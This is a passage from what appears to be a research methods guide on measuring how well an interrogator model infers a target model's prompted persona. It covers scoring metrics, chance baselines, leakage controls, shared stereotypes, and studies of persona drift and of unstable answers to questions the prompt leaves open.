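A judge model rates how well the two descriptions match. It can recognise paraphrases, and it should treat "loves children" and "can't stand children" as opposites. An experimenter could adapt the scale in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), where a judge rates whether a reply fits a personality profile, from 1 (clearly inconsistent) to 5 (clearly consistent), with 3 for mixed or uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues more simply asked GPT-4o whether a reconstructed prompt and the original would probably produce similar outputs. They allowed it to answer "unclear" and counted only the "yes" answers.

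Judges need a shuffled baseline too. Krishnappa and colleagues had three judge models rate the relevance of answers from 1 to 5. Answers paired with the right question averaged 4.07 to 4.59, depending on the judge, and answers paired with a different question averaged about 1.2. The judges' scores covered most of the scale, although they also differed little between the five models.

The judge in *Measure what Matters* was much less discriminating. It rated generated personas on ten qualities, such as realism and consistency, and its average was exactly 5 out of 5 on eight of them, where human raters averaged 4.27 to 4.86. If a judge gives almost everything full marks, its ratings can't distinguish an excellent guess from a mediocre one. Mixing shuffled pairs in with the real ones would reveal this problem, provided the judge isn't told which are which.

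### Which personas get confused

When there are only a few possible personas, the experimenter can use an attribution matrix to show how often each one is mistaken for each of the others. The matrix has a row for each true persona and a column for each guess, with correct guesses on the diagonal.

Amin and colleagues' experiment is a good example, although it had no interrogator. They collected 41,300 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, sorted the posts into five groups and had GPT-4o write a persona for each group. Models playing the five personas then discussed whether agents should act without permission. A program assigned each of the 44 messages in the discussion to the persona whose profile the message most resembled.

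The published matrix contains average probabilities, so the table summarises each row with the counts that the paper reports.

| True persona | Messages | Assigned correctly | Assigned to another persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Modder | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Degen Trader | 9 | 8 | 1, to the Chaos Agent |
| Chaos Agent | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Loyal Companion | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Existentialist | 9 | 3 | 6, mostly to the Chaos Agent and the Loyal Companion |

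Overall, the program was right for 33 of 44 messages, or 75%. Chance was 20%, so the corrected score is 0.69. But the program identified only three of the Existentialist's nine messages correctly and assigned the rest to other personas. That is weak evidence that it can recognize the Existentialist at all, since random guessing would do at least as well about 26% of the time. Without the Existentialist, accuracy would be 86%.

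Amin and colleagues suggest that the Existentialist's group of posts may have been too indistinct, or that several kinds of agent use philosophical language. The Self-Modder was easy to recognise because of its technical vocabulary. All 44 messages came from one discussion, so they are not independent tests, and another topic might have produced different confusions.

Each row of a confusion matrix shows how often the interrogator recognises a persona, and each column shows how often a particular guess is correct. If an interrogator says "teacher" whenever it is unsure, it may recognise every teacher, but many of the targets it calls teachers will have other personas.

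### Confidence and "cannot tell"

An interrogator that is 95% sure of "teacher" and one that is 30% sure get the same credit under exact match. To distinguish them, the experimenter can ask for a probability for every value and calculate the Brier score:

B = Σᵥ (qᵥ − yᵥ)²

Here qᵥ is the probability the interrogator gives to value v, and yᵥ is 1 for the true value and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. The table shows three possible answers about an occupation from the list of ten.

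| Probabilities given | Score if the target is a teacher | Score if the target is a professor |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 100% | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher 70%, professor 20%, the others share 10% | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 10% for each occupation | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an attribute has two values and the interrogator believes that one of them has probability p. If it reports q instead, its expected score is

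2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 4(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q = p. Overstating or understating confidence makes it worse.

Giving equal probability to all n values of an attribute always produces a Brier score of 1 − 1/n. The average of these scores over the schema's eight attributes is 0.68, which is the chance baseline. The corrected score is 1 − B/0.68, where B is the average Brier score, so a B of 0.34 gives a corrected score of 0.50.

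To measure calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy, the experimenter groups the guesses by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose an interrogator gets 42 of 60 guesses right (70%) at 90% confidence, and 24 of 40 right (60%) at 60% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. An interrogator can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything about the persona, for example by always assigning 10% to each of ten equally common occupations.

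There is reason to expect poor calibration. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy when it estimated people's traits from their writing.

If the interrogator may answer "cannot tell", the experimenter has to decide what that answer is worth. Suppose it gets five of eight attributes right, gets one wrong and declines to answer two. Treating the two as errors gives 5/8 = 63%, which discourages honesty. Leaving them out gives 5/6 = 83%, but then an interrogator could score 100% by answering only the easiest question. A compromise is c@1, which Bao and colleagues use alongside the Brier score when testing whether two texts come from the same persona. With c correct answers and u unanswered questions out of K, it is

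c@1 = (c + u × c/K) / K

The interrogator in the example scores (5 + 2 × 5/8) / 8 = 78%. One that answered a single question correctly and declined the other seven would score only 23%.

"Cannot tell" is sometimes the right answer. The village teacher's prompt doesn't mention agreeableness, so there is nothing to compare a guess with. The experimenter should leave such attributes out of the accuracy score and count separately how often the interrogator makes a confident claim about them.

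### A minimum report

If there is room for only one figure, exact match corrected for chance is the best choice, because readers can recalculate it and it doesn't depend on an embedding model. A fuller report should include at least the following:

- the number of personas, and the accuracy for each attribute next to the accuracy of always guessing its most common value
- the average accuracy before and after correction for chance, with a margin of error based on the number of personas, not the number of conversations
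- for cosine similarity or a judge's rating, the exact model used, the raw average, and the averages for randomly shuffled personas and for personas with the same occupation
- for a line-up, the number of candidates and how the experimenter chose them
- the results for each persona or type of persona, as an attribution matrix if there are few enough
- the share of "cannot tell" answers, and the Brier score if the interrogator gave probabilities
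- the guesses and the true personas themselves, so that other researchers can apply a different score

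## Checking that a good score means what it seems to mean

An interrogator can beat every chance baseline without inferring anything from the target's behaviour. For example, the target may have quoted its own prompt, or the interrogator may have suggested the answer in a question. To rule out explanations like these, the experimenter can change one part of the experiment at a time and see how the score changes.

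### Seven controls

| Control | What the experimenter does | False explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No persona | Interviews the same base model without a persona | The guess describes the base model's usual character |
| 2. No questions | Asks for a guess before the interview | The interrogator's instructions reveal the answer |
| 3. No self-disclosure | Deletes the target's direct statements about its persona | The interrogator copied what the target stated |
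| 4. Masked questions | Hides the interrogator's turns from whoever makes the guess | The questions suggested the answer |
| 5. Unseen personas | Uses personas that played no part in developing the method | The method works only on the personas used to tune it |
| 6. Different interrogator | Uses a model from another developer | The two models share stereotypes |
| 7. Repeated runs | Repeats the interviews | The result was luck |

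Running the controls in this order saves work, because there is no point in analysing the transcripts if the interrogator scores just as well before asking anything.

The no-persona control matters most when some values are more common than others in the answer key, which is likely when a language model writes the personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used an automatic sentiment tool and found that personas became more positive and more subjective as a model added more detail to them. A base model that seems kind and hardworking by default would match many such personas without following its prompt.

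In the no-questions control, the interrogator guesses the persona from its usual instructions alone, including the schema if it normally sees one. It should do no better than always guessing the most common value. If it does better, the experimenter should look for leakage, such as a file name that contains the occupation.

The helper that deletes self-disclosures has to know the answer key, so a different model has to make the guess. The helper should not leave labels such as "job removed", because they show what the target talked about. Deleting text also shortens the transcript, which could lower the score by itself. Scoring a second version with the same amount of unrelated text removed would show how much of the drop comes from length.

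Masking the questions has a similar side effect, since some replies make no sense without them. The experimenter can also show only the questions. If the questions were fixed in advance, they can't reveal anything about a particular target, so guesses should be no better than chance. But adaptive questions may reveal the persona legitimately, because an interrogator that has just heard about a classroom will ask about lessons.

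The unseen personas should be invented people, so that the interrogator can't recognise a famous character. To test a different interrogator, the experimenter can first have the new model read the existing transcripts, which compares how well the models interpret the same conversations. The experimenter can then have the new model conduct its own interviews, which also tests how well it asks questions.

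A model can give consistent ratings across repeated runs and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* had a small OpenAI model rate participants' Big Five traits three times from the same interviews. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, depending on the trait. But no model in the study produced trait ratings that correlated above 0.25 with the participants' own questionnaire scores.

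Yang and colleagues cover the last two controls, but they don't include a target without a persona, collect a guess before the interview, or delete any self-disclosures.

### An invented set of results

Suppose an experimenter tests 200 personas. They are split evenly among ten occupations and among four degrees, but 70% of them are highly conscientious. Each control changes only one thing in the experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

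| Condition | Occupation | Education | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| Full experiment | 82 | 55 | 74 |
| No persona | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| No questions | 11 | 25 | 70 |
| No self-disclosure | 61 | 27 | 73 |
| Masked questions | 76 | 49 | 72 |
| Unseen personas | 80 | 53 | 73 |
| Different interrogator | 70 | 54 | 71 |
| Five repeated runs (range) | 80–84 | 52–58 | 72–75 |

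The average score for the full experiment is 70%, twice the 35% you would get by always guessing the most common value. But only the result for occupation is good evidence of inference.

Conscientiousness has the second-highest score, but that score is only 4 points above the baseline, so the interrogator would do almost as well by calling every target conscientious. The score's standard error is also about 3 points. The narrow range across repeated runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same 200 personas.

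The education score falls to about chance once the self-disclosures are removed. The interrogator learned the target's degree when the target stated it and inferred almost nothing from other evidence.

Occupation falls too, but only to 61%, still far above 10%. The different interrogator does about equally well on education but worse on occupation, so it can evidently copy a stated degree but is worse at using indirect clues to a job. This table can't show whether it is worse at interpreting the conversation in general or the original interrogator shares stereotypes with the target.

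### What the reader can see

In their 2025 study of persona dialogue, Occhipinti and colleagues tested how much it matters which parts of a transcript the judge sees. The judge always saw the target speaker's turns, while the researchers hid or showed the other speaker's turns and biography. Random guessing would pick the right biography one time in three.

The dialogues came from film scripts or from Llama 3.1 8B playing both speakers, with or without extra training on film dialogue. A separately trained version of Llama did most of the judging, but people also judged some of the dialogues from the scripts and from the Llama with the extra training. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

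| Dialogue and judge | Target's turns only | With other speaker's turns | With other speaker's biography | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts, model judge | 57.7 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Trained model, model judge | 51.5 | 51.7 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Untrained model, model judge | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Scripts and trained model, human judges | 35.1 | 47.4 | 44.9 | 50.9 |

For film scripts, giving the model judge the other speaker's words barely helped, but giving it that speaker's biography raised its accuracy by almost 23 points. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that speakers adapt to each other. The judge may instead have matched the two biographies directly, since biographies of people from the same film often share a setting or mention the other person. Testing the judge with the biographies but no dialogue would help separate these explanations.

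People did little better than chance when they saw only the target's turns. These percentages are rough because they come from only 360 human judgements across the four conditions. In interviews afterwards, the judges said that several biographies often seemed plausible and that they chose between them based on a small detail.

The untrained model was the easiest to identify because it copied its biography. In about 41% of its dialogues, the speaker used at least one rare word from the biography, compared with 5% for the trained model and 6% for film scripts. Most persona experiments use prompted models without such training, so they probably have the same problem, and a high score may partly reflect how much the target copies.

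In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), the same researchers, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, tested what happens when the other speaker knows the target's biography. When the judge could read both speakers' turns, its accuracy on the trained model's dialogues rose from 78.9% to 84.3%. When the judge saw the other speaker's biography but not their turns, accuracy stayed at about 85% whether or not that speaker knew the target's biography. The extra information therefore came through the other speaker's turns.

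Searching for copied words would miss much of this leakage. Even in dialogues where the other speaker used no rare words from the target's biography, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. The other speaker may have paraphrased the biography or steered the conversation towards its subjects. The same could happen in a persona experiment if whoever writes the questions has seen the answer key.

The two studies also show how much a score depends on the judge. With only the target's turns visible, the judge identified the untrained model's speakers 73.5% of the time in 2025 and 97.1% in 2026, although the rate of copying was almost the same. The difference most likely comes from the judge, which the researchers trained differently the second time, but other details of the experiments also differed.

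### PersonaEval

A low score can also mislead, because the reader may miss evidence in the transcript. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested readers on dialogue written by people. Each case has two turns. The first speaker is named, and the model has to identify the second from four candidates, or five in one part of the test. In the four-candidate parts, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the right one's.

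The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while people scored 90.8%. The gap is hard to interpret, for three reasons:

- The researchers removed easy cases. They started with more than 110,000 and kept 28,565, dropping very short replies and every case where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. The remaining cases are hard for Qwen-max and perhaps for similar models, so the scores don't apply to ordinary dialogue.
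- People and models answered different questions. The 20 participants each had 50 cases that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 would score 0% on those cases, compared with 64.8% on the whole benchmark. Zhou and colleagues argue that choosing hard cases makes the human score conservative, but cases that are hard for a model need not be hard for people.
- Some cases have faulty candidates. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn". Another marks Tywin Lannister as the answer, while the explanation argues for Tyrion.

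The dialogues from novels also include the characters' private thoughts, which an interrogator would never see. But an interrogator can ask more questions, while a reader in PersonaEval sees only one reply.

All the models in PersonaEval are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, which asked judges to rate how well a reply fits a personality. When the wrong option was the opposite trait, such as low instead of high agreeableness, GPT-5.4 rated the right match higher in 97% of cases. When the wrong options involved a different trait, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness, it rated the right match highest in only 45% to 47% of cases. Ties apparently counted as failures, which explains part of the drop.

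This matters for Yang and colleagues' schema, which lists the five traits as alternative values. An interrogator that has to choose between "openness" and "agreeableness" has the harder task. Before trusting any reader, an experimenter can test it on transcripts with known answers and similar alternatives.

### Stereotypes shared by both models

Suppose a persona is a nurse who enjoys yoga. The target talks only about night shifts, and the interrogator guesses both the job and the hobby. Nothing in the transcript supports the guess about yoga. It is correct because the interrogator and the model that wrote the persona both associate nurses with yoga.

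Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) provide a useful way to detect this in *The Personalization Mirage*. They wrote or collected 150 descriptions of users, divided equally among people who fit common stereotypes, people who defy them, and neutral cases. One user who defies them is a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Twelve models received three facts about each user and did tasks such as recommending a gift or describing the user's apartment. A judge then checked whether the three facts supported each claim the model made about the user, regardless of whether the claim was true.

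Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. The rate was 44.8% for stereotypical users and 37.0% for those who defied stereotypes. It was much higher for describing an apartment (59%) than for choosing a gift (27%). An interrogator that can answer "undetermined" would probably invent less, because these tasks encourage models to fill in details.

The models were poor at reporting which of their claims were unsupported. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge labelled 49%. A separate model should therefore check the evidence for an interrogator's guesses.

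*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to attackers who try to learn about an agent's user. An attacker gets credit for a claim only if it matches the agent's hidden information and is based on something the agent visibly did. In persona inference, the experimenter could report two scores, one for all correct guesses and one for correct guesses with supporting evidence.

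Personas that defy stereotypes are a more direct test. If the interrogator identifies hobbies 80% of the time for stereotypical personas and 35% for the others, much of its apparent skill comes from stereotypes. The experimenter should write both groups in the same style and with the same level of detail.

To test whether models from the same developer understand each other especially well, the experimenter needs two interrogators and two targets. Suppose models A and B are right this often:

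| Interrogator | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 72% | 76% |

The average is 78% when the interrogator and target are the same model and 71% when they differ. Each model appears equally often in both averages, so the 7-point gap can't come from one model being a better interrogator or an easier target. The gap could still reflect shared habits of wording as well as shared stereotypes.

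In *PsyPlay*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 both to play characters with assigned traits and to identify those traits from the dialogue. It identified them correctly about 80% of the time. Human judges agreed with 88% of its trait judgements in a separate sample, so people could recognise the traits too. But people share many of GPT-3.5's stereotypes, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that it played and recognised the traits as stereotypes.

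*PsyPlay* also shows how filtering can make a test too easy. The researchers started with 8,000 dialogues and published only the 4,745 in which GPT-3.5 had recognised the traits. An interrogator tested on those dialogues would see only cases that another model had already solved.

### Why real people are harder to read

Models do much worse when they infer the personalities of real people. Zhu and colleagues used interviews with 518 adults, who each spoke for about 15 minutes about subjects such as daily activities and difficult experiences. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings correlated with participants' questionnaire scores at 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.13 for agreeableness, and less than 0.07 for the other three traits. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help. Models trained on the interviews reached at most 0.255.

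These correlations can't be compared directly with cosine similarities or percentages of correct guesses, but they suggest that recognising a prompted persona is much easier.

One is that the participants' questionnaire scores are imperfect. Each person answered only ten items, two per trait. If a questionnaire has reliability R, meaning that a share R of the variation in its scores reflects real differences, then

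observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If the questionnaire had a fairly low reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25 / √0.6 ≈ 0.32. Random errors in the questionnaire therefore explain only a small part of why the correlation is low.

Prompted personas may also be caricatures. Suppose the clues in a person's speech equal their trait score plus random noise. If s is the spread of the trait scores and n is the spread of the noise, the correlation between clues and scores is

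r = s / √(s² + n²)

With s = 1 and n² = 15, the correlation is 1 / √(1 + 15) = 0.25. If prompts push the traits 2.5 times as far from the average, the correlation rises to 2.5 / √(6.25 + 15) = 0.54. The exaggeration would more than double the correlation without the reader becoming any more skilled.

Some evidence supports this explanation. *PsyPlay* took its combinations of traits from real people's questionnaires, but told the model to show each trait "a bit", "very" or "extremely". Stronger levels were easier to recognise. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that persona instructions, and not just demographic labels, were the main cause of polarised results in simulated social networks. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), people trying to spot AI-written personas treated stereotypes as a sign of AI authorship. This is weaker evidence, because they sometimes misjudged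 human-written personas for the same reason.

However, exaggeration doesn't always make a trait easy to see, as Zou and colleagues found with their extreme chatbots.

Copying has the most direct support, because Occhipinti and colleagues measured it and could identify the models that copied most easily. A prompted target may repeat the adjectives in its prompt, whereas people rarely describe their personality in the words of a questionnaire. Shared stereotypes are plausible but less well tested. The interviews may also have contained too little evidence of personality, since the interviewers were not trying to reveal it.

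An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by giving targets real people's trait scores and asking the targets the same interview questions. If the correlations stayed near 0.25, the questions or the reader would be the likely problem. If they rose sharply, the experimenter could remove copied words and see how much of the increase remained.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

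A description may match the answer key and still not help much in predicting what the target will do next. The best evidence on this comes from interviews with people. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as conflicts between two obligations. GPT-5 tried to predict their answers from different parts of the interview.

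| Basis for the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Full interview with follow-up questions | 40.0% |
| Summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The interviews made no reliable difference. With only 46 participants, a small benefit is possible, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about three points.

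The same interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 made two guesses about each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality test. Adding the follow-up questions raised its success rate from 32.6% to 54.3%. Two random guesses would succeed 12.5% of the time, or 24% for people who reported two types. The follow-ups improved guesses about people's personality types but not predictions of their decisions.

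To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model check the transcripts. For 85% of GPT-5's errors on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. For example, someone may say they value loyalty without revealing what they would do if a friend asked them to lie.

The researchers also had the model look for evidence without seeing the participants' answers or GPT-5's predictions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but the answer this evidence favoured was correct in only 35% of those cases. The most common answer was correct in 48% of them.

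Knowing the answers affected these checks. When the model knew them, it found evidence for 63% of the correct predictions it examined and only 15% of the wrong ones. When it didn't, GPT-5's accuracy was about the same with evidence (43%) as without it (41%). In persona inference too, whoever judges whether the transcript supports a guess should not know the correct answer.

These results may not apply to prompted personas. A few sentences in a prompt could affect a target's decisions more consistently than personality affects a person's. They could also have no effect outside the subjects they mention, where the target would follow the base model's habits.

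An experimenter can test whether the inferred description predicts the target's behavior by writing multiple-choice situations that the interview didn't cover and giving them to the target in new conversations. A separate model then predicts the answers three times: with no information about the target, with the inferred description, and with the true persona. Suppose it is right 45%, 57% and 65% of the time. The inferred description then provides (57 − 45) / (65 − 45) = 60% of the improvement from the true persona. Repeating the predictions with another target's description would show whether the improvement depends on using the right target's description.

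If the true persona doesn't improve the predictions either, the persona may have no effect on the target in those situations, or the predicting model may be unable to use it. The lack of improvement may therefore not be due to the interrogator.

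## When the target does not show its persona, or hides it

An interrogator may guess wrong because it asked poor questions or misread the answers, or because the target never expressed its persona. The score is the same in both cases, but a better interrogator would help only in the first.

### Finding the cause of a wrong guess

Suppose the target's persona is a village teacher, but the interrogator decides it is an accountant. The experimenter can check whether the transcript contained the right clues by showing it to a new reader, along with the true persona and several similar ones. If readers usually pick the right persona in cases like this, the transcripts contained the clues and the interrogator missed them.

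A failure to detect the persona may still be due to the questions. The experimenter, who knows the personas, can write better questions for each one and put them to both the target and the same base model without a persona. A reader then sees the persona and the two unlabelled sets of answers, and judges which set came from the target. With 20 personas, someone choosing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the reader does that well, the targets do express their personas when asked the right questions. If the reader does no better than chance, the targets probably aren't expressing them. Asking both models the same questions also guards against leading questions, because an answer suggested by the question will tend to appear in both sets.

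Some targets play their role only partly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, and a judge model gave each reply one of three labels:

- fully role-playing: the model takes on the role and doesn't mention being an AI
- somewhat role-playing: the model still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role
- no role-playing: the model refuses the role or doesn't take it on

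When given roles such as researcher or lawyer, the models typically still identified as AI. One, for example, described itself as a language model that could "provide legal advice and assistance". These roles resemble the helpful assistant that chatbots play by default. Lu and colleagues compared the models' internal activity across roles and found that "teacher" was among the five closest to Llama 3.3 70B's default. A village teacher who explains things patiently may therefore be hard to tell apart from a chatbot with no persona.

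An experimenter can use the same labels to check how many targets played their personas. Suppose 150 of 200 targets did so fully, and the interrogator identified the occupations of 120 of them and of 5 of the other 50. Its accuracy is 80% on the targets that showed their personas and 62.5% overall. The 80% is the better measure of the interrogator's skill, but reporting it alone would hide that a quarter of the prompts didn't fully work. The judge applying the labels may be too generous because it already knows the role.

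### The base model's style

A target that plays its persona well will still sound like its base model. Roytburg and Ippolito measured the influence of both persona and base model in their simulated social network, using 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier given only the word and letter patterns in a single text identified the base model 92% of the time and the persona 32.6% of the time.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because there were five base models and 43 personas. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the model and 2.3% for the persona. One way to put the results on the same scale is to convert them to bits. If all n options are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, a guess that is right with probability p provides

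log₂ n − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(n − 1)

bits of information, where H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The classifier's guesses about the base model then provide 1.76 of a possible 2.32 bits, or 76%. Its guesses about the persona provide 0.88 of 5.43 bits, or 16%. The base model is still much easier to recognise after allowing for the number of options.

The persona was much easier to identify from longer samples. When Roytburg and Ippolito joined each agent's posts together, word patterns identified the persona 73% of the time, and an embedding model raised this to 83%. Another embedding model, designed to capture only writing style, identified the persona 22% of the time and the base model 76% of the time. In this experiment, then, the persona showed mainly in what the agents wrote about, and the base model in how they wrote.

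An interrogator shouldn't expect to reach 83%, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of all 43 personas. Each persona's prompt also included up to five posts by the real AI agent the persona imitated, so the targets had ready-made topics to write about.

The base model's style probably distorts guesses about temperament more than guesses about occupation. Typical phrases from GLM-4 included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Gemma 4's included "stop trying". An interrogator might conclude that every GLM-4 target is agreeable and every Gemma target is blunt, whatever their prompts specify. Interviewing the same models without personas would reveal the mistake.

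Some base models also express personas more clearly than others. Classifiers trained separately on each model's texts identified the persona with accuracy ranging from 22% for Qwen3 32B to 51% for Gemma 4 31B. An interrogator could therefore do much worse on one target than on another, even if its skill stayed the same.

### Roles that mask a temperament

A persona's role can change how its personality comes across. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 one of three roles: a partner in casual chat, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there. The prompt also set one Big Five trait to high or left them all open, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Each of the 54 combinations had 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated GPT-5.2's traits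 from 1 to 5.

The table shows how much of the variation in the English ratings came from each factor when the prompt set no style. The figures are estimates based on a statistic called omega squared. "Combination" means that the trait prompt's effect differed between roles.

| Trait | Trait prompt | Role | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25.4% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
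| Extraversion | 29.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Agreeableness | 5.3% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Neuroticism | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Neuroticism showed clearly in every role. For openness, the target's role (chatting or in a shop) mattered more than whether its prompt called for the trait. But when the analysis also included dialogues with an emotional or rational style, the trait prompt mattered more, accounting for 30.5% of the variation against 24.7% for the role. The analysis compared only high traits with unspecified ones, so it doesn't show how well a target would express introversion or carelessness.

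The salesperson role seemed to reduce the differences between personas. In an exploratory plot, the average profiles of all the salespeople except those with high neuroticism were close together. If an interrogator can't tell an open-minded salesperson from a conscientious one, it may be because both are behaving like salespeople.

Communication style had an even larger effect on some traits. In casual chat, it accounted for 64% of the variation in conscientiousness, compared with 7% for the trait prompt. For agreeableness, the figures were 45% and 10%. When the prompt specified no trait, targets with a rational style seemed more conscientious and less extraverted, while those with an emotional style seemed more agreeable and more neurotic. This is a problem for Yang and colleagues' schema, which treats "emotional" as a communication style separate from personality. An interrogator could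 easily mistake an emotional persona for an agreeable or neurotic one.

Nagao and colleagues used no human judges. They checked Gemini's English ratings against those of a second model. The two models' scores for individual dialogues correlated at 0.50 for agreeableness and 0.76 to 0.90 for the other traits, so the results for agreeableness are the least certain.

The experimenter can test whether a role is masking a trait by keeping the trait prompt and changing the situation. For example, the interrogator could talk to the salesperson about a weekend away instead of a washing machine. If the trait appears only in casual conversation, the prompt does affect behaviour, but the sales role masks the trait.

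### Drift over a long conversation

A persona can also fade as the conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* measured this in seven models from four families, playing eight fictional characters such as Michael Scott and HAL 9000. Each character had two kinds of conversation, both about 100 turns long. One was an interview about the character's life and opinions. The other was a series of requests from real chatbot users, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

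The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked a set of test questions at each point so they could compare answers to the same question after different amounts of conversation. A judge model also rated the replies in the conversations on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on staying in character.

In the conversations made up of user requests, these ratings were significantly below their starting level by turn 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final turns. But in both kinds of conversation, answers to test questions about the character's own experiences or expertise were worse at every checkpoint after the start, the first of which came after about 11 turns.

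As the characters faded, their Big Five profiles moved away from the correct ones and towards those of the same models without a persona. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished a model's replies in character from its ordinary replies, and found 41% fewer at the end than at the start. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the models hadn't lost access to the prompt. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

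All eight characters in the experiment have strong personalities. An ordinary teacher already sounds more like a default assistant, so drift toward the default might be harder to notice, although the experiment didn't test this.

In an interview of three to ten turns, the risk of drift seems small if the questions are about the target and larger if they are mostly tasks. The interrogator can limit drift by keeping each task short and starting a new conversation for each one.

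A target can also drift towards its conversation partner. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, gave GPT-3.5 either a "creative" persona, high on all five personality traits, or an "analytical" one, low on all five. When each agent wrote a story alone, a classifier could identify its persona from the kinds of words it used 98.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66%, compared with about 50% for random guessing, when each agent first read a story by an agent with the other persona. The creative agents changed their language more than the analytical ones. The interaction consisted of reading a single story, and GPT-3.5 is now very old, so newer models may be less easily influenced.

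The two kinds of drift need different tests. If the target is drifting towards its default, its later replies should resemble those the same model gives without a persona. If it is copying the interrogator, its style should change when an interrogator with a different style asks the same questions.

### Details the prompt leaves open

When the interrogator asks about something the prompt doesn't cover, such as where the persona went to university, the target usually has to make up an answer. Experiments with guessing games suggest that this answer isn't fixed before the target gives it.

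*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play a version of Twenty Questions. A model received ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions from another model. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the check couldn't influence the game. The table shows how often the model's choice changed from one turn to the next.

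| Model | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Each of these models changed its choice at least once in 95% or more of its games. An observer might not notice, because the answers could fit both the old choice and the new one. For example, a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. Reasoning before answering made the choice more stable in some cases and less stable in others. The choice stayed the same only when the researchers wrote it into the text the model could see.

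Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, explain why better models wouldn't solve this by themselves. In a standard chat, the model produces each reply y from the conversation so far, H, and the latest question, x:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over replies. Suppose the village teacher's prompt doesn't name a university, and nothing in the conversation rules out either Leeds or Lyon. The interrogator asks, "Was it in France?" A target that had privately chosen one of them would have to say yes for Lyon and no for Leeds. But because the choice was never written down, H and x are the same in both cases, and so is the model's probability of saying yes.

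The argument doesn't apply to attributes in the persona prompt, because the model can read the prompt on every turn. It also doesn't apply to targets that keep private notes. When Baldelli and colleagues added a private memory that the model updated each turn, the model could keep the same secret, while systems that only retrieved facts from earlier conversation could not.

One of their tests is close to persona inference. A model plays a patient with an illness it chooses, and a program asks about symptoms. The researchers then copy the conversation several times. In one copy they ask what the illness is, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular illness that fits the symptoms so far. A consistent patient confirms only the illness it named. The standard models failed the test regardless of size, sometimes confirming several illnesses and sometimes denying the one they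 had named.

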